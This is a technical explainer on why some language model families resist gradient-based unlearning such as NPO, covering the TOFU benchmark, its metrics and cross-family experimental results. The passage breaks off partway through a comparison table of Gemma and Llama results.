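# Why some language model families resist machine unlearning by gradient-based methods such as NPO

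## What unlearning is and what it means for a model to resist it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen content from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. In large language models, that content may be private details about a person, copyrighted text or instructions for building weapons. The usual method is to train the model further with an objective that makes the unwanted text less probable. The results can differ greatly between model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3. With the same method, some models lose the content, some keep it, and some stop writing sensible sentences.

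### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, often billions of them. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and after each batch the training algorithm uses the gradient to shift the weights slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen collection of text. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many developers add preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to answers they rejected.

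No stage of training stores a fact in a separate place. Training on a sentence about a novelist's birthplace changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the same weights also encode grammar, geography and facts about other novelists. As Ly writes in *Evaluating BalDRO for LLM Unlearning*, this is why nobody can delete the fact like a row from a database. Retraining the model without the content would remove it, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use such a retrained model as the standard for success in *Negative Preference Optimization*. However, retraining a large model is usually too expensive.

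Experiments show the effects of shared weights. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to unlearn ten invented authors. The model's answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its answers about general facts hardly changed.

### The objective, gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient-based unlearning usually minimises a sum of two terms:

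total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss applies to the forget set, the examples the model should unlearn. The retain loss applies to the retain set, the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, and is commonly the ordinary training loss. The coefficient λ weights the retain loss against the forget loss. A large λ helps preserve behaviour on the retain set but slows forgetting, so setting λ too high can make any model appear to resist unlearning.

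Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest forget loss. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss to try to undo the original training, so each step lowers the log-probability of the forget answers. But a log-probability has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size, so the weights keep changing long after the example is forgotten. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general ability and outputs gibberish.

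Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a preference-optimization loss, which needs a preferred and a rejected answer, by dropping the preferred one. It compares the probability the model gives to an answer it should forget with the probability given by a reference model, a frozen copy from before unlearning. NPO's updates are initially as strong as those of gradient ascent, but they weaken as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

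NPO dates from 2024 and is now a standard baseline. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning experiments, compares it with seven other methods, including SimNPO, which drops the reference model that NPO uses, and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget text.

### The TOFU procedure

Unlearning is hard to evaluate on real knowledge because nobody knows exactly what data a web-trained model was trained on, and retraining it without the data to be forgotten, for comparison, is too expensive. TOFU, the benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, avoids both problems by using facts about fictitious people.

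1. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. The team fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because a looser prompt had produced authors born mostly in the 1970s whose book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers".
2. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs. In the original work this took five passes through the data, and the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a word-matching score that runs from 0 to 1.
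3. The experimenter fine-tunes a second copy of the same starting model on everything except the forget set. This is the retain-only model. The forget01 split leaves out two authors (40 questions), forget05 ten authors and forget10 twenty.
4. The unlearning method goes to work on the model from step 2.
5. The experimenter compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model on the forget set, and checks separately what it can still do.

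Researchers still use this procedure. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses it alongside MUSE, which works with real books and news articles, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge. The supporting tools have changed, and OpenUnlearning now supplies common metric definitions and ready-made Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (weights). Dorna and colleagues added these models after users ran into quality and tokenization problems with the original Llama 2 and Phi-1.5 models.

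Steps 2 and 3 have to be done separately for every model. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) had to fine-tune both versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 themselves for *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, because the benchmark offered none. Two families in a results table therefore differ in more than their pretraining. One may have learned the invented authors more thoroughly than the other. They also split text into tokens differently, expect questions in different formats, and each have their own retain-only model to match.

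### What the scores measure

The basic measurement is the truth ratio. For each question, the benchmark holds a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. One author's "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", for instance, and a wrong version has "Romance" in its place. Then

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased right answer

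with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average. Its truth ratio is 0.25, a sign that it knows the fact. A model with no knowledge of the author should come out much nearer to 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it trained on. Readers have to watch the direction here, since OpenUnlearning also has a version with the right answer on top, right ÷ (right + wrong), where the same model scores 0.8 and a higher number means more remaining knowledge.

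Forget quality (FQ) is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget questions with those of the retain-only model. The p-value is computed from the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. By TOFU's convention, a value above 0.05 means the test does not detect a difference between the two models. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm of FQ, so −2 means 0.01.

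A p-value is a strange score because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. On forget01, which has only 40 questions, the gap moves in steps of 1/40. A gap of 12/40 passes with a p-value of 0.054, but 13/40 fails with 0.029, so one question can decide the result. On forget10, which has 400 questions, a gap of about 1/10 is enough to fail. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the reference answer uses the original wording or a paraphrase.

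Forget quality also falls when a model unlearns too much. A model that gives the right answer a far lower probability than the retain-only model does is also easy to distinguish from it. Dorna and colleagues ranked gradient ascent with a retain loss last of eight methods for a similar reason. It erased the most, but ended up far from the retain-only model. When they left out the scores that measure that distance, it ranked first.

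Model utility (MU) measures how well a model retains what it should still know after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a truth-ratio score, each computed on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on questions about general facts. The smallest component dominates a harmonic mean. If eight of the nine numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a severe loss could not hide in an average, but a reader cannot tell from a utility of 0.000 alone whether all nine components have collapsed or only one.

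In OpenUnlearning, a higher gibberish score is better, and 0.9 means mostly readable text. The name suggests the opposite, which has caused confusion. The framework runs a small text classifier on the model's answers to the forget questions and, according to Turani and colleagues, reports the average probability of the "clean" class. The classifier's model card, Hugging Face's *autonlp Gibberish Detector 492513457*, gives the example "I love Machine Learning!", labelled "clean" with a score of 0.99. Dorna and colleagues include the fluency score in a utility measure where higher is also better. Ly took the metric from the same framework but describes it as the share of incoherent outputs and marks lower values as better. If her figures are the framework's unaltered output, that description is backwards and her high scores indicate fluent answers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*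 (2026) reports a different measure, the percentage of gibberish responses, for which lower is better.

### Three failures that go by one name

Resistance can usefully be defined as failure to reach the forgetting target at acceptable utility, using a stated method and a stated amount of searching for good settings. It therefore depends on both the model and the method. Turani and colleagues found that UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, caused almost no forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Llama on forget01, a split covering two authors. On forget05, which covers ten, UNDIAL was the strongest existing method in a model of the same size. Someone who had tried only forget01 might have called the model resistant.

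Ly gives an example of successful unlearning in Llama-3.2-1B. Before NPO, the model correctly named an invented Taiwanese author as Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Afterward it answered "Chia-Hsiao Lee", a fluent and plausible guess that a model never trained on facts about the author might make. A similar test could ask an unlearned model for the birthplace of Tomas Verhalen, another invented writer, who was born in Riga.

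A model that still answers "Tomas Verhalen was born in Riga" after unlearning has under-forgotten. Its forget quality stays near zero, though its utility may still be high. Maini and colleagues saw this with all four of their original methods on forget01, where even ten passes through the forget set did not raise forget quality above 0.05. The cause can simply be a small step size or too few passes, so a report of under-forgetting is weak evidence about the model unless the method's settings were tuned first. Dorna and colleagues give every method 27 tuning trials before comparing results.

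A model that outputs "Tomas was was was was was was" has collapsed. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent replied "always always always" to questions about the forget set, the retain set, real authors and world facts. Its answer probability and ROUGE on the forget set were both zero, so those scores alone would suggest complete forgetting. Collapse can also be partial. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, the typical gibberish under NPO consists of repeated sentences. OpenUnlearning's gibberish score covers only answers to forget questions, so it can miss damage elsewhere. If a model writes fluent English about Verhalen but has lost the retain set, only model utility would show it.

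Suppose a model answers a question about the novelist Tomas Verhalen with "I'm afraid I have no information about that author", but completes "The novelist Tomas Verhalen grew up in the city of" with "Riga". This is suppression, in which the model no longer gives the answer in the tested form but still contains the information. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rephrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Dorna and colleagues also retrained unlearned models briefly on the forget set, and many recovered the content faster than a retain-only model learned it.

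Forget quality detects some suppression. When Turani and colleagues added an instruction to refuse questions about the forget set, forget quality on forget01 stayed at 0.003, because the instruction left the probability of the true answer largely unchanged. Their own method redirects the model's internal activity while it answers but never changes its weights, so the content remains in the model, as they acknowledge. It still reaches a forget quality of 0.77 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. A model can therefore pass this test when the content is only suppressed, and ruling that out requires other tests. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a second language model to grade the answers to several paraphrases of each question, some preceded by hints in the prompt, and counts the worst result.

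## What the NPO loss predicts about which models will resist

The NPO loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the forget answers before and during unlearning. It has no separate term for developer, architecture or size, so a model family can affect the outcome only through these probabilities and through how weight updates change them and the model's other behavior. The formula predicts which starting conditions should make forgetting slow, incomplete or destructive, and published measurements support some of these predictions.

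### How the update fades

For one question in the forget set, let p be the probability that the model now gives to the full answer, and p_ref the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed, averaged over the forget set, is

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

where β is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Let D be the amount by which the answer's log-probability has fallen below the reference, so that D = log p_ref − log p. Its unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Substituting D turns the loss into (2/β) × log(1 + exp(−βD)). The derivative with respect to log p is 2/(1 + exp(βD)), so the chain rule gives

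NPO gradient = 2/(1 + exp(βD)) × gradient of log p

Gradient ascent uses the same gradient of log p, so for any single answer, NPO's gradient points in the same direction as gradient ascent's and differs only in size. The multiplier 2/(1 + exp(βD)) is usually called the NPO weight, though it is not one of the model's own weights.

| Fall D, in nats | Factor by which the probability has shrunk | NPO weight at β = 0.1 | NPO weight at β = 0.5 |
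|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.24 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.013 | 3 × 10^−11 |

The first update always has its full weight of 1, because the model starts out identical to its reference. β controls how quickly the weight shrinks as the forget text becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.5, chosen by tuning. At that value, the update has almost vanished once the forget text's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats.

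Zhang and colleagues prove how much NPO slows the drift away from the original model, but only for logistic regression with plain gradient descent and nearly unrelated forget examples, so the theorem gives no rate for a language model. In that setting, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

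### Longer answers and finer tokenizers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so D is the sum of the falls in its tokens' log-probabilities. If unlearning has lowered each token's log-probability by 1 nat, each token has 37% of its original probability. With β = 0.1, a 10-token answer then has D = 10 and an NPO weight of 0.54, while a 50-token answer has D = 50 and a weight of 0.013. NPO applies one weight to the whole answer, so it has nearly stopped acting on any of the 50 tokens. Some tokens can also fall more than others, and if generic words account for most of D, the update can fade while the name or date that matters is still probable.

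NPO nevertheless unlearns longer answers faster at first, because their gradients add up over more tokens. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of training to argue that NPO needs fewer steps to unlearn a longer response. Working through that model with β = 0.1 shows that a 50-token answer leads a 10-token answer until each has lost about 0.76 nats per token, then falls behind. By the time the short answer has lost 3 nats per token, the long one has lost only 1.3, so which one looks resistant depends on when training stops.

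In Fan and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B on forget05, NPO's forget quality was lower on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81), which is the same direction as in the early phase. Both values are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the evidence for a real difference is weak, although Fan and colleagues call NPO ineffective on short answers.

The same arithmetic suggests that the tokenizer also matters, although this inference is untested. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts an answer into 40 tokens and another's cuts it into 60. A total fall of 50 nats switches off the update in both models, but that is 1.25 nats per token in the first and 0.83 in the second. Scores that adjust for length, such as the truth ratio, would then change less in the second model. Part of this difference may cancel in forget quality, which compares each model with a retain-only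 counterpart that uses the same tokenizer.

### Why a near-certain answer may move late and then fall fast

At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The log-probability of the correct token is its own logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Differentiating gives

gradient on the correct token's logit = 1 − (probability of the correct token)

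When a token's probability is 0.999, this gradient is 0.001, and at 0.5 it is 0.5. NPO multiplies it by a weight that starts at 1, so the tokens predicted with the most certainty initially receive the smallest gradients.

Take, as an example, a vocabulary of two tokens, with gradient ascent acting directly on the two logits in very small steps. Lowering the correct token's probability from 0.999 to 0.5 then takes about 127 times as long as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.001. Starting at 0.9 would make the drop to 0.5 about 100 times faster. The NPO weight has little effect during this drop, because halving the probability adds only 0.69 nats to D, which leaves the weight at 0.97 when β = 0.1.

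*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a penalty on probabilities. When the correct token has nearly all the probability, a large change in logits barely changes that probability. If there is only one competing token and the gap between their logits shrinks from 10 to 7, the correct token's probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words in any order, offer a parallel. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) proves that the gradient of an existing forget loss vanishes at tokens the model predicts with near certainty, so training stalls on the tokens that most need forgetting. The paper's replacement reverses the order of the comparison inside the loss and keeps a gradient at those tokens. Unlearning with it works at least as well on two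 models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. This result supports the mechanism but does not test it for NPO, because the loss is not NPO and the method also changes how answers are masked.

After the slow start, the gradient grows towards 1 and stays there under gradient ascent. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows for a simple feedforward network that the logits then grow without limit. The same answer could therefore seem under-forgotten at one checkpoint and contribute to collapse a few dozen steps later.

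Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. They ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps, and most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. However, their learning rate also rose gradually over the first epoch, roughly 12 steps, which would by itself delay the damage. They attribute the excessive damage to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, which passed 10^17 around step 30. That number overstates the push on the logits, because the factor multiplies the gradient of p, which shrinks along with p. At the correct token's logit, the product is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1 but is a problem because it does not fade as p shrinks.

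The optimizer weakens the prediction of a slow start. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's average recent gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so the updates would be nearly the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. Zhang and colleagues, who used the variant AdamW, describe it as scale-invariant in practice. But Adam does not even out the gradients that different tokens contribute to the same weight. In a mixed batch, tokens with probability 0.5 still outweigh tokens with probability 0.999, and a large retain gradient can still outweigh a small forget gradient. A model that is near-certain of every forget answer might therefore show little delay, while one that is certain of only some might forget unevenly.

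By the same reasoning, Adam could partly undo NPO's fading. If the NPO weight drops to 0.01 for every answer and there is no retain loss, Adam's division by the recent gradient size gradually returns the step to its earlier size. With a retain loss, the retain gradient also contributes to the divisor, so the fading has more effect. Zhang and colleagues observed a stable plateau with AdamW on TOFU, but their learning rate also declined to zero over the run.

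The starting model also influences what replaces the forgotten token. According to *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), lowering one token's logit passes its probability to the others roughly in proportion to what they already had. If the correct token starts at 0.99 and the runner-up at 0.008, the runner-up rises to about 0.8 as the correct token's probability nears zero. When the runner-up is a synonym, the model still gives the same information. The exact gradient favours the runner-up even more, since it raises each competing logit in proportion to that token's probability. Two models equally certain of the correct word can therefore replace it with different words.

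### Reference model bias

NPO weights an answer by how far its log-probability has fallen since unlearning began, regardless of its current value. Fan and colleagues call the result reference model bias. Suppose two answers now have the same log-probability, −30. One started at −1 and has fallen 29 nats, so with β = 0.1 its NPO weight is 0.10. The other started at −25 and has fallen 5 nats, so its weight is 0.76. NPO therefore pushes about seven times as hard on the second answer, which the model was already unlikely to produce before unlearning.

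To test this, Fan and colleagues split the forget05 questions into two halves and trained Llama-2-7B on the retain set and only one of the halves. The model strongly memorized that half, and they call the half left out of training weakly memorized. They then ran unlearning on both halves together.

| | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, strongly memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
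| Forget quality, weakly memorized half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Fan and colleagues explain NPO's failure on the memorized half by arguing that a high reference probability makes the NPO weight smaller for memorized answers. This is false at the first step, when every answer has a weight of 1, as they say a few paragraphs later. The bias can appear only once the probabilities have changed. Until then, the small logit gradient of near-certain tokens is at least as good an explanation for the slow unlearning of that half.

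The comparison is also extreme because one half was entirely new to the model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary differences in how well a model has memorized its forget set. The 0.01 before unlearning is odd, because the retain-only model had not seen that half either. Training on the memorized half may have shifted the truth ratios on the rest. On the ordinary forget05 split, where the model had trained on all the answers, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79, so uneven memorization may matter more than strong memorization.

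SimNPO's success does not isolate the reference model as the cause either. For an answer of L tokens its loss is

SimNPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + p^(β/L))

This removes p_ref and also averages the log-probability over the tokens. Fan and colleagues let β go to zero, which leaves gradient ascent with each answer's log-probability divided by the answer's length. Forget quality was much better than without the division, so the length adjustment evidently accounts for part of the effect.

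In a smaller, more closely controlled experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on artificial sequences that moved between numbered states, with one group of sequences to retain and two to forget. When they left one forget group out of the original training, NPO's forgetting of the two groups differed more than SimNPO's when both methods reduced performance on the retained group equally. Architecture and tokenization were identical throughout, so in this setting a difference in starting knowledge can produce uneven forgetting within one model family.

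### The G-effect and the cost to other knowledge

Even a well-balanced forget loss changes weights that other answers depend on. Wang and colleagues estimate this side effect with the G-effect, a number computed at each training step. For any set of data it is the dot product of two gradients:

G-effect = (gradient of the ordinary loss on that data) · (gradient of the unlearning loss)

Training moves the weights against the second gradient, so if the dot product is negative, a small step raises the ordinary loss on the data. A good method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

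Gradient ascent uses the ordinary forget gradient with its sign reversed. Its G-effect on the forget set is therefore minus the squared length of that gradient, so a small enough step always promotes forgetting. Its G-effect on the retain set is minus the dot product of the forget and retain gradients. The more the two gradients point the same way, the more retained ability the model loses for each unit of forgetting.

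The NPO weight multiplies an answer's contribution to forgetting and the damage it does by the same number, so it cannot improve the ratio between them for that answer. It can help only by stopping unlearning earlier or by shifting weight from one answer to another. On Llama-2-7B, with 5% of TOFU to forget, Wang and colleagues found that the weight favored answers that did little damage but also contributed less to forgetting. Some answers that contributed a lot to forgetting and did little damage received small weights, and a group with intermediate weights of 0.4 to 0.6 did considerable damage. Overall, NPO did less damage than gradient ascent but still harmed performance on the retained data unless a retain loss compensated.

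These estimates assume small steps, plain gradient descent and a loss whose curvature has little effect, but the experiments used AdamW. Wang and colleagues list neglecting curvature as a drawback. They also computed the G-effect for only one large model because it takes so much computation, so their results cannot be used to rank model families. The G-effect does give a precise meaning to the idea that one model's knowledge is more entangled than another's.

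*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reaches a related conclusion without language models. In logistic regression, statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets causes alternating ascent and descent to move the model further and further from the retrained model. Ascent-based methods also fail in the paper's experiments on neural networks.

On TOFU, the forget and retain sets overlap considerably. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the retain set covers 44% of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers. They argue that as NPO's gradient weakens, the retain loss keeps the probability of shared phrasing from falling and determines where forgetting stops. To locate that point, they measured the correct token's lead over the most likely alternative at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of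 method and model size, the lead stayed above that of the retain-only model. The exception was a model whose general ability had collapsed.

This is good evidence that the methods stop short, but weaker evidence that fading forget gradients are the cause. Several of the 14 methods have forget gradients that do not fade, yet they stopped in the same narrow band. For these methods, Yin and colleagues have to assume that the retain loss has a restraining effect, because they do not derive it. All three models in the main comparison belong to the Llama 3 family.

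### When the trained model lacks the information to forget correctly

So far the target has been the behaviour of a retain-only model. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study whether a method can find that target given only the trained model and the examples to delete. NPO without a retain loss is such a method, since its reference model is a copy of the trained one.

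In the simplest case, a program learns a threshold by returning the smallest number with a positive label. One dataset has positives at 3, 5 and 8, and another has them at 3, 9 and 12, so both produce the threshold 3. If the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An unlearning method has the same model and request to work from in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

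The general lower bound rests on three assumptions:

- The output distribution must stay within a distance ε of the retraining result, for every dataset and every deletion request up to a given size. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1. Before the comparison, the retrained model also passes through the unlearning method with an empty request.
- Given an empty request, the method must return a model close to the one it received. Otherwise a method that always produced the same useless model would satisfy the first condition.
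- There are N datasets that yield the same trained model but clearly separate models after the same deletion.

Let u be an upper bound on the chance that either retraining or the empty request lands outside the region belonging to its dataset. Then

ε ≥ log N + (α/(α − 1)) × log(1 − u)

The proof relies on the method having a single output distribution for all N cases. That distribution must divide a total probability of 1 among N separate regions, so it must be far from at least one target. With N = 1,000 and u near zero, ε must be at least about 6.9. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, no finite ε works for every dataset.

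A companion theorem gives the minimum amount of information a trained model must store about its data. With 100 examples from a suitable domain of 102,400 possible values, the ordinary threshold contains 10 bits of information about the dataset, but supporting deletions of up to 20 examples with almost no error requires about 200 bits.

The bound is a worst-case result, and its guarantee is much stricter than passing a TOFU test. It doesn't cover methods that add a retain loss. Radić and colleagues leave its application to contemporary architectures for future work, so it can't yet explain why a particular Llama or Qwen model failed. But it suggests that memorization can help unlearning as well as hinder it. A model that stores more about its whole training set gives a forget-only method more information to use, even if high certainty about the forget answers slows NPO at the start.

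### Starting properties that could differ between families

Each of the following could make one family appear more resistant than another under NPO. None belongs to a family's design alone, so a fair comparison has to measure or match them:

- Certainty about the forget answers. Near-certain tokens should move late, at least relative to less certain ones. More passes of fine-tuning can produce this certainty in any family, and so can frequent exposure in pretraining.
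- The spread of that certainty across the forget set. A mixture of well-known and barely known answers invites uneven forgetting, even when the average probability is the same.
- The number of tokens per answer, which depends on the tokenizer and on the style of answer that the experimenter trains. At a given β, it changes how far each token falls before the update fades.
- The model's second choice for each key word. A synonym in second place lets the information survive, while a plausible wrong name does not.
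- The alignment of forget and retain gradients. It depends on the wording of the two datasets as well as on how the network represents them, so researchers would have to compute it for both models on the same questions.
- The response of the logits to a change in the weights. The gradient of 1 − p applies at the output, and each network translates it into weight changes through its own internal activations. A learning rate that suits one family can be too low for a second and destructive for a third, which would look like resistance or collapse until someone tuned it.

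## The same unlearning recipe applied to different model families

The most direct way to test whether model family matters is to run the same recipe on models from several developers. Ly did this with NPO in 2026, in a project for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. One of her models became almost indistinguishable from its retain-only reference, and another lost all measurable utility. But differences between the runs could explain part of this gap, and the families rank in a different order in other teams' results.

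### Ly's results for five models

Ly used TOFU's forget01 split of 40 questions and five instruction-tuned models: Meta's Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. All five runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10^−5, two epochs, 16 questions per update, β = 1, and a retain loss with the same weight as the forget loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Gibberish score | Largest gap between the distributions (calculated) |
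|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.792 | 4/40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.405 | 0.483 | 0.925 | 8/40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.054 | 0.573 | 0.923 | 12/40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.003 | 0.332 | 0.876 | 16/40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.893 | 17/40 or 18/40 |

The last column is calculated from Ly's figures. With only 40 questions, each rounded p-value matches only one or two possible gaps between the unlearned model's truth ratios and those of its reference.

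From the first row to the fourth, the gap grows by only four questions per row, while forget quality falls from 0.990 to 0.003. Llama-3.1-8B passes TOFU's threshold of 0.05 by a single question. Qwen3-8B and Mistral are one or two questions apart, too few to rank them. Even Mistral's truth ratios overlap considerably with those of the reference, since with no overlap the gap would be 40/40 and the p-value about 2 × 10^−23.

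The Llamas also differ widely among themselves. The gaps for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, which belong to the same family, differ by four questions, as much as the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Including Llama-2-7B, from an earlier generation, doubles the spread within Meta's models. Ly reports one figure per model and no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of a four-question difference would recur in a second run.

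### Whether Mistral collapsed

Ly concludes that NPO made Mistral collapse entirely. The utility of 0.000 in her table supports this, but the gibberish score of 0.893 probably doesn't, because a high score probably means fluent text, despite her description of it. Turani and colleagues report 0.90 for Llama models that have learned the TOFU authors and not yet unlearned anything. If a high score meant nonsense, those models would be writing nonsense before any unlearning.

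Mistral's answers to the forget questions were therefore probably fluent, and Llama-2-7B, which has the best forget quality of Ly's five models, would be the least fluent. Ly interprets the score inconsistently. In her text, she treats a high gibberish score together with high forget quality as a sign of collapse, but in a table caption she treats the same combination as evidence of clean forgetting.

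That leaves the utility of 0.000 as the only evidence of collapse, and a single near-zero component is enough to produce it. The evaluation is probably not at fault, because the same Mistral model kept a utility of 0.448 when Ly combined NPO with BalDRO, a method that gives more weight to the answers that are hardest to forget. NPO evidently seriously damaged at least one of Mistral's abilities, but the published figures do not show whether the damage was general.

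Qwen3-8B's loss of utility is also hard to measure, because Ly gives no utility scores from before unlearning. With BalDRO, its utility was 0.453, so it probably started at least that high and lost utility under NPO, which left it at 0.332. Its low forget quality could mean that it kept too much information about the two authors or that it forgot too much to match a model trained only on the retain set.

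### Short runs and unequal starting points

Ly calls her results preliminary because the runs were short and she tried few settings. If an epoch is one pass through the 40 forget questions, two epochs at 16 questions per update give only about five updates.

Ly's choice of β = 1 makes those few updates matter even more. At that value, the NPO weight falls to 0.095 once an answer's log-probability has dropped by 3 nats. For a 40-token answer, that drop lowers the length-adjusted probability by only about 7%, which would hardly change a truth ratio. The forget loss should therefore nearly switch off before the model has forgotten much, unless a single update overshoots. Llama-2-7B did forget, plausibly because an update overshot. If so, the outcome for each model would depend on how far its first few updates moved it, and the same learning rate could be too small for one model and destructive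 for another. Ly did not measure this, but it would explain why the same five updates barely satisfied the test in one model and ruined another's utility.

The three Llamas came from OpenUnlearning already fine-tuned on TOFU, but no such versions existed for Qwen3-8B and Mistral, so Ly fine-tuned those two herself for five epochs. She warns that differences in this fine-tuning may account for part of the results.

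Ly also does not describe a retain-only model for Qwen3-8B or Mistral. If these models were compared to a Llama reference, their scores would partly measure how far they differ from Llama on these questions, even with perfect unlearning.

Ly also notes that Mistral AI has not documented how it trained version 0.3 of Mistral, so she cannot verify that the retain loss suits the model. This concern seems less serious than the other problems, because she had just trained the model on the TOFU answers with the same loss.

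### One Llama under two recipes

Turani and colleagues also ran NPO on Llama-3.2-1B with forget01. They used a learning rate of 1 × 10^−5, β = 0.1, 32 questions per update and ten epochs, about 12 updates in total. Forget quality was 0.003, compared with 0.405 in Ly's run.

The gap was 16 of 40 questions instead of 8. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B also differ by eight questions in Ly's results, so changing the recipe on one Llama model made as much difference as switching from that model to Qwen. The gentler recipe left utility at 0.59, compared with 0.483 in Ly's run, so the two runs may have stopped at different points on the trade-off between forgetting and utility.

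Turani and colleagues report a second measure that helps to interpret such low values. OpenUnlearning calls it a memorization score, but it rises as a model forgets, so "forgetting score" is a clearer name. It combines four tests:

- how easily the model completes an answer from its opening words;
- how much of the answer it reproduces exactly;
- how probable it finds a paraphrase of the answer;
- how strongly it prefers the right answer to wrong ones.

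Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.07 before unlearning and 0.43 after NPO, about two thirds of the way to the retain-only model's 0.62. A variant of RMU reached only 0.09, which is almost no forgetting, yet its forget quality was also 0.003. Because the same forget quality can accompany substantial forgetting or hardly any, Ly's 0.003 for Qwen3-8B does not show that the model kept the facts.

With these settings, the Llama 3 models behaved much more alike than in Ly's experiment. NPO's forgetting scores on forget01 were 0.43, 0.41 and 0.36 for the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each model's utility stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

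### Gemma and Qwen with the Llama recipe

Turani and colleagues extended their comparison to Google's Gemma 4 and to Qwen 3.5, with a retain-only reference for each model. They did not report results for plain NPO on the two new families, so SimNPO is the closest method available.

| Model | Forgetting score on forget01: SimNPO / retain-only | Utility on forget01: before → after | Utility on forget05: before → after |
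|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 / 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
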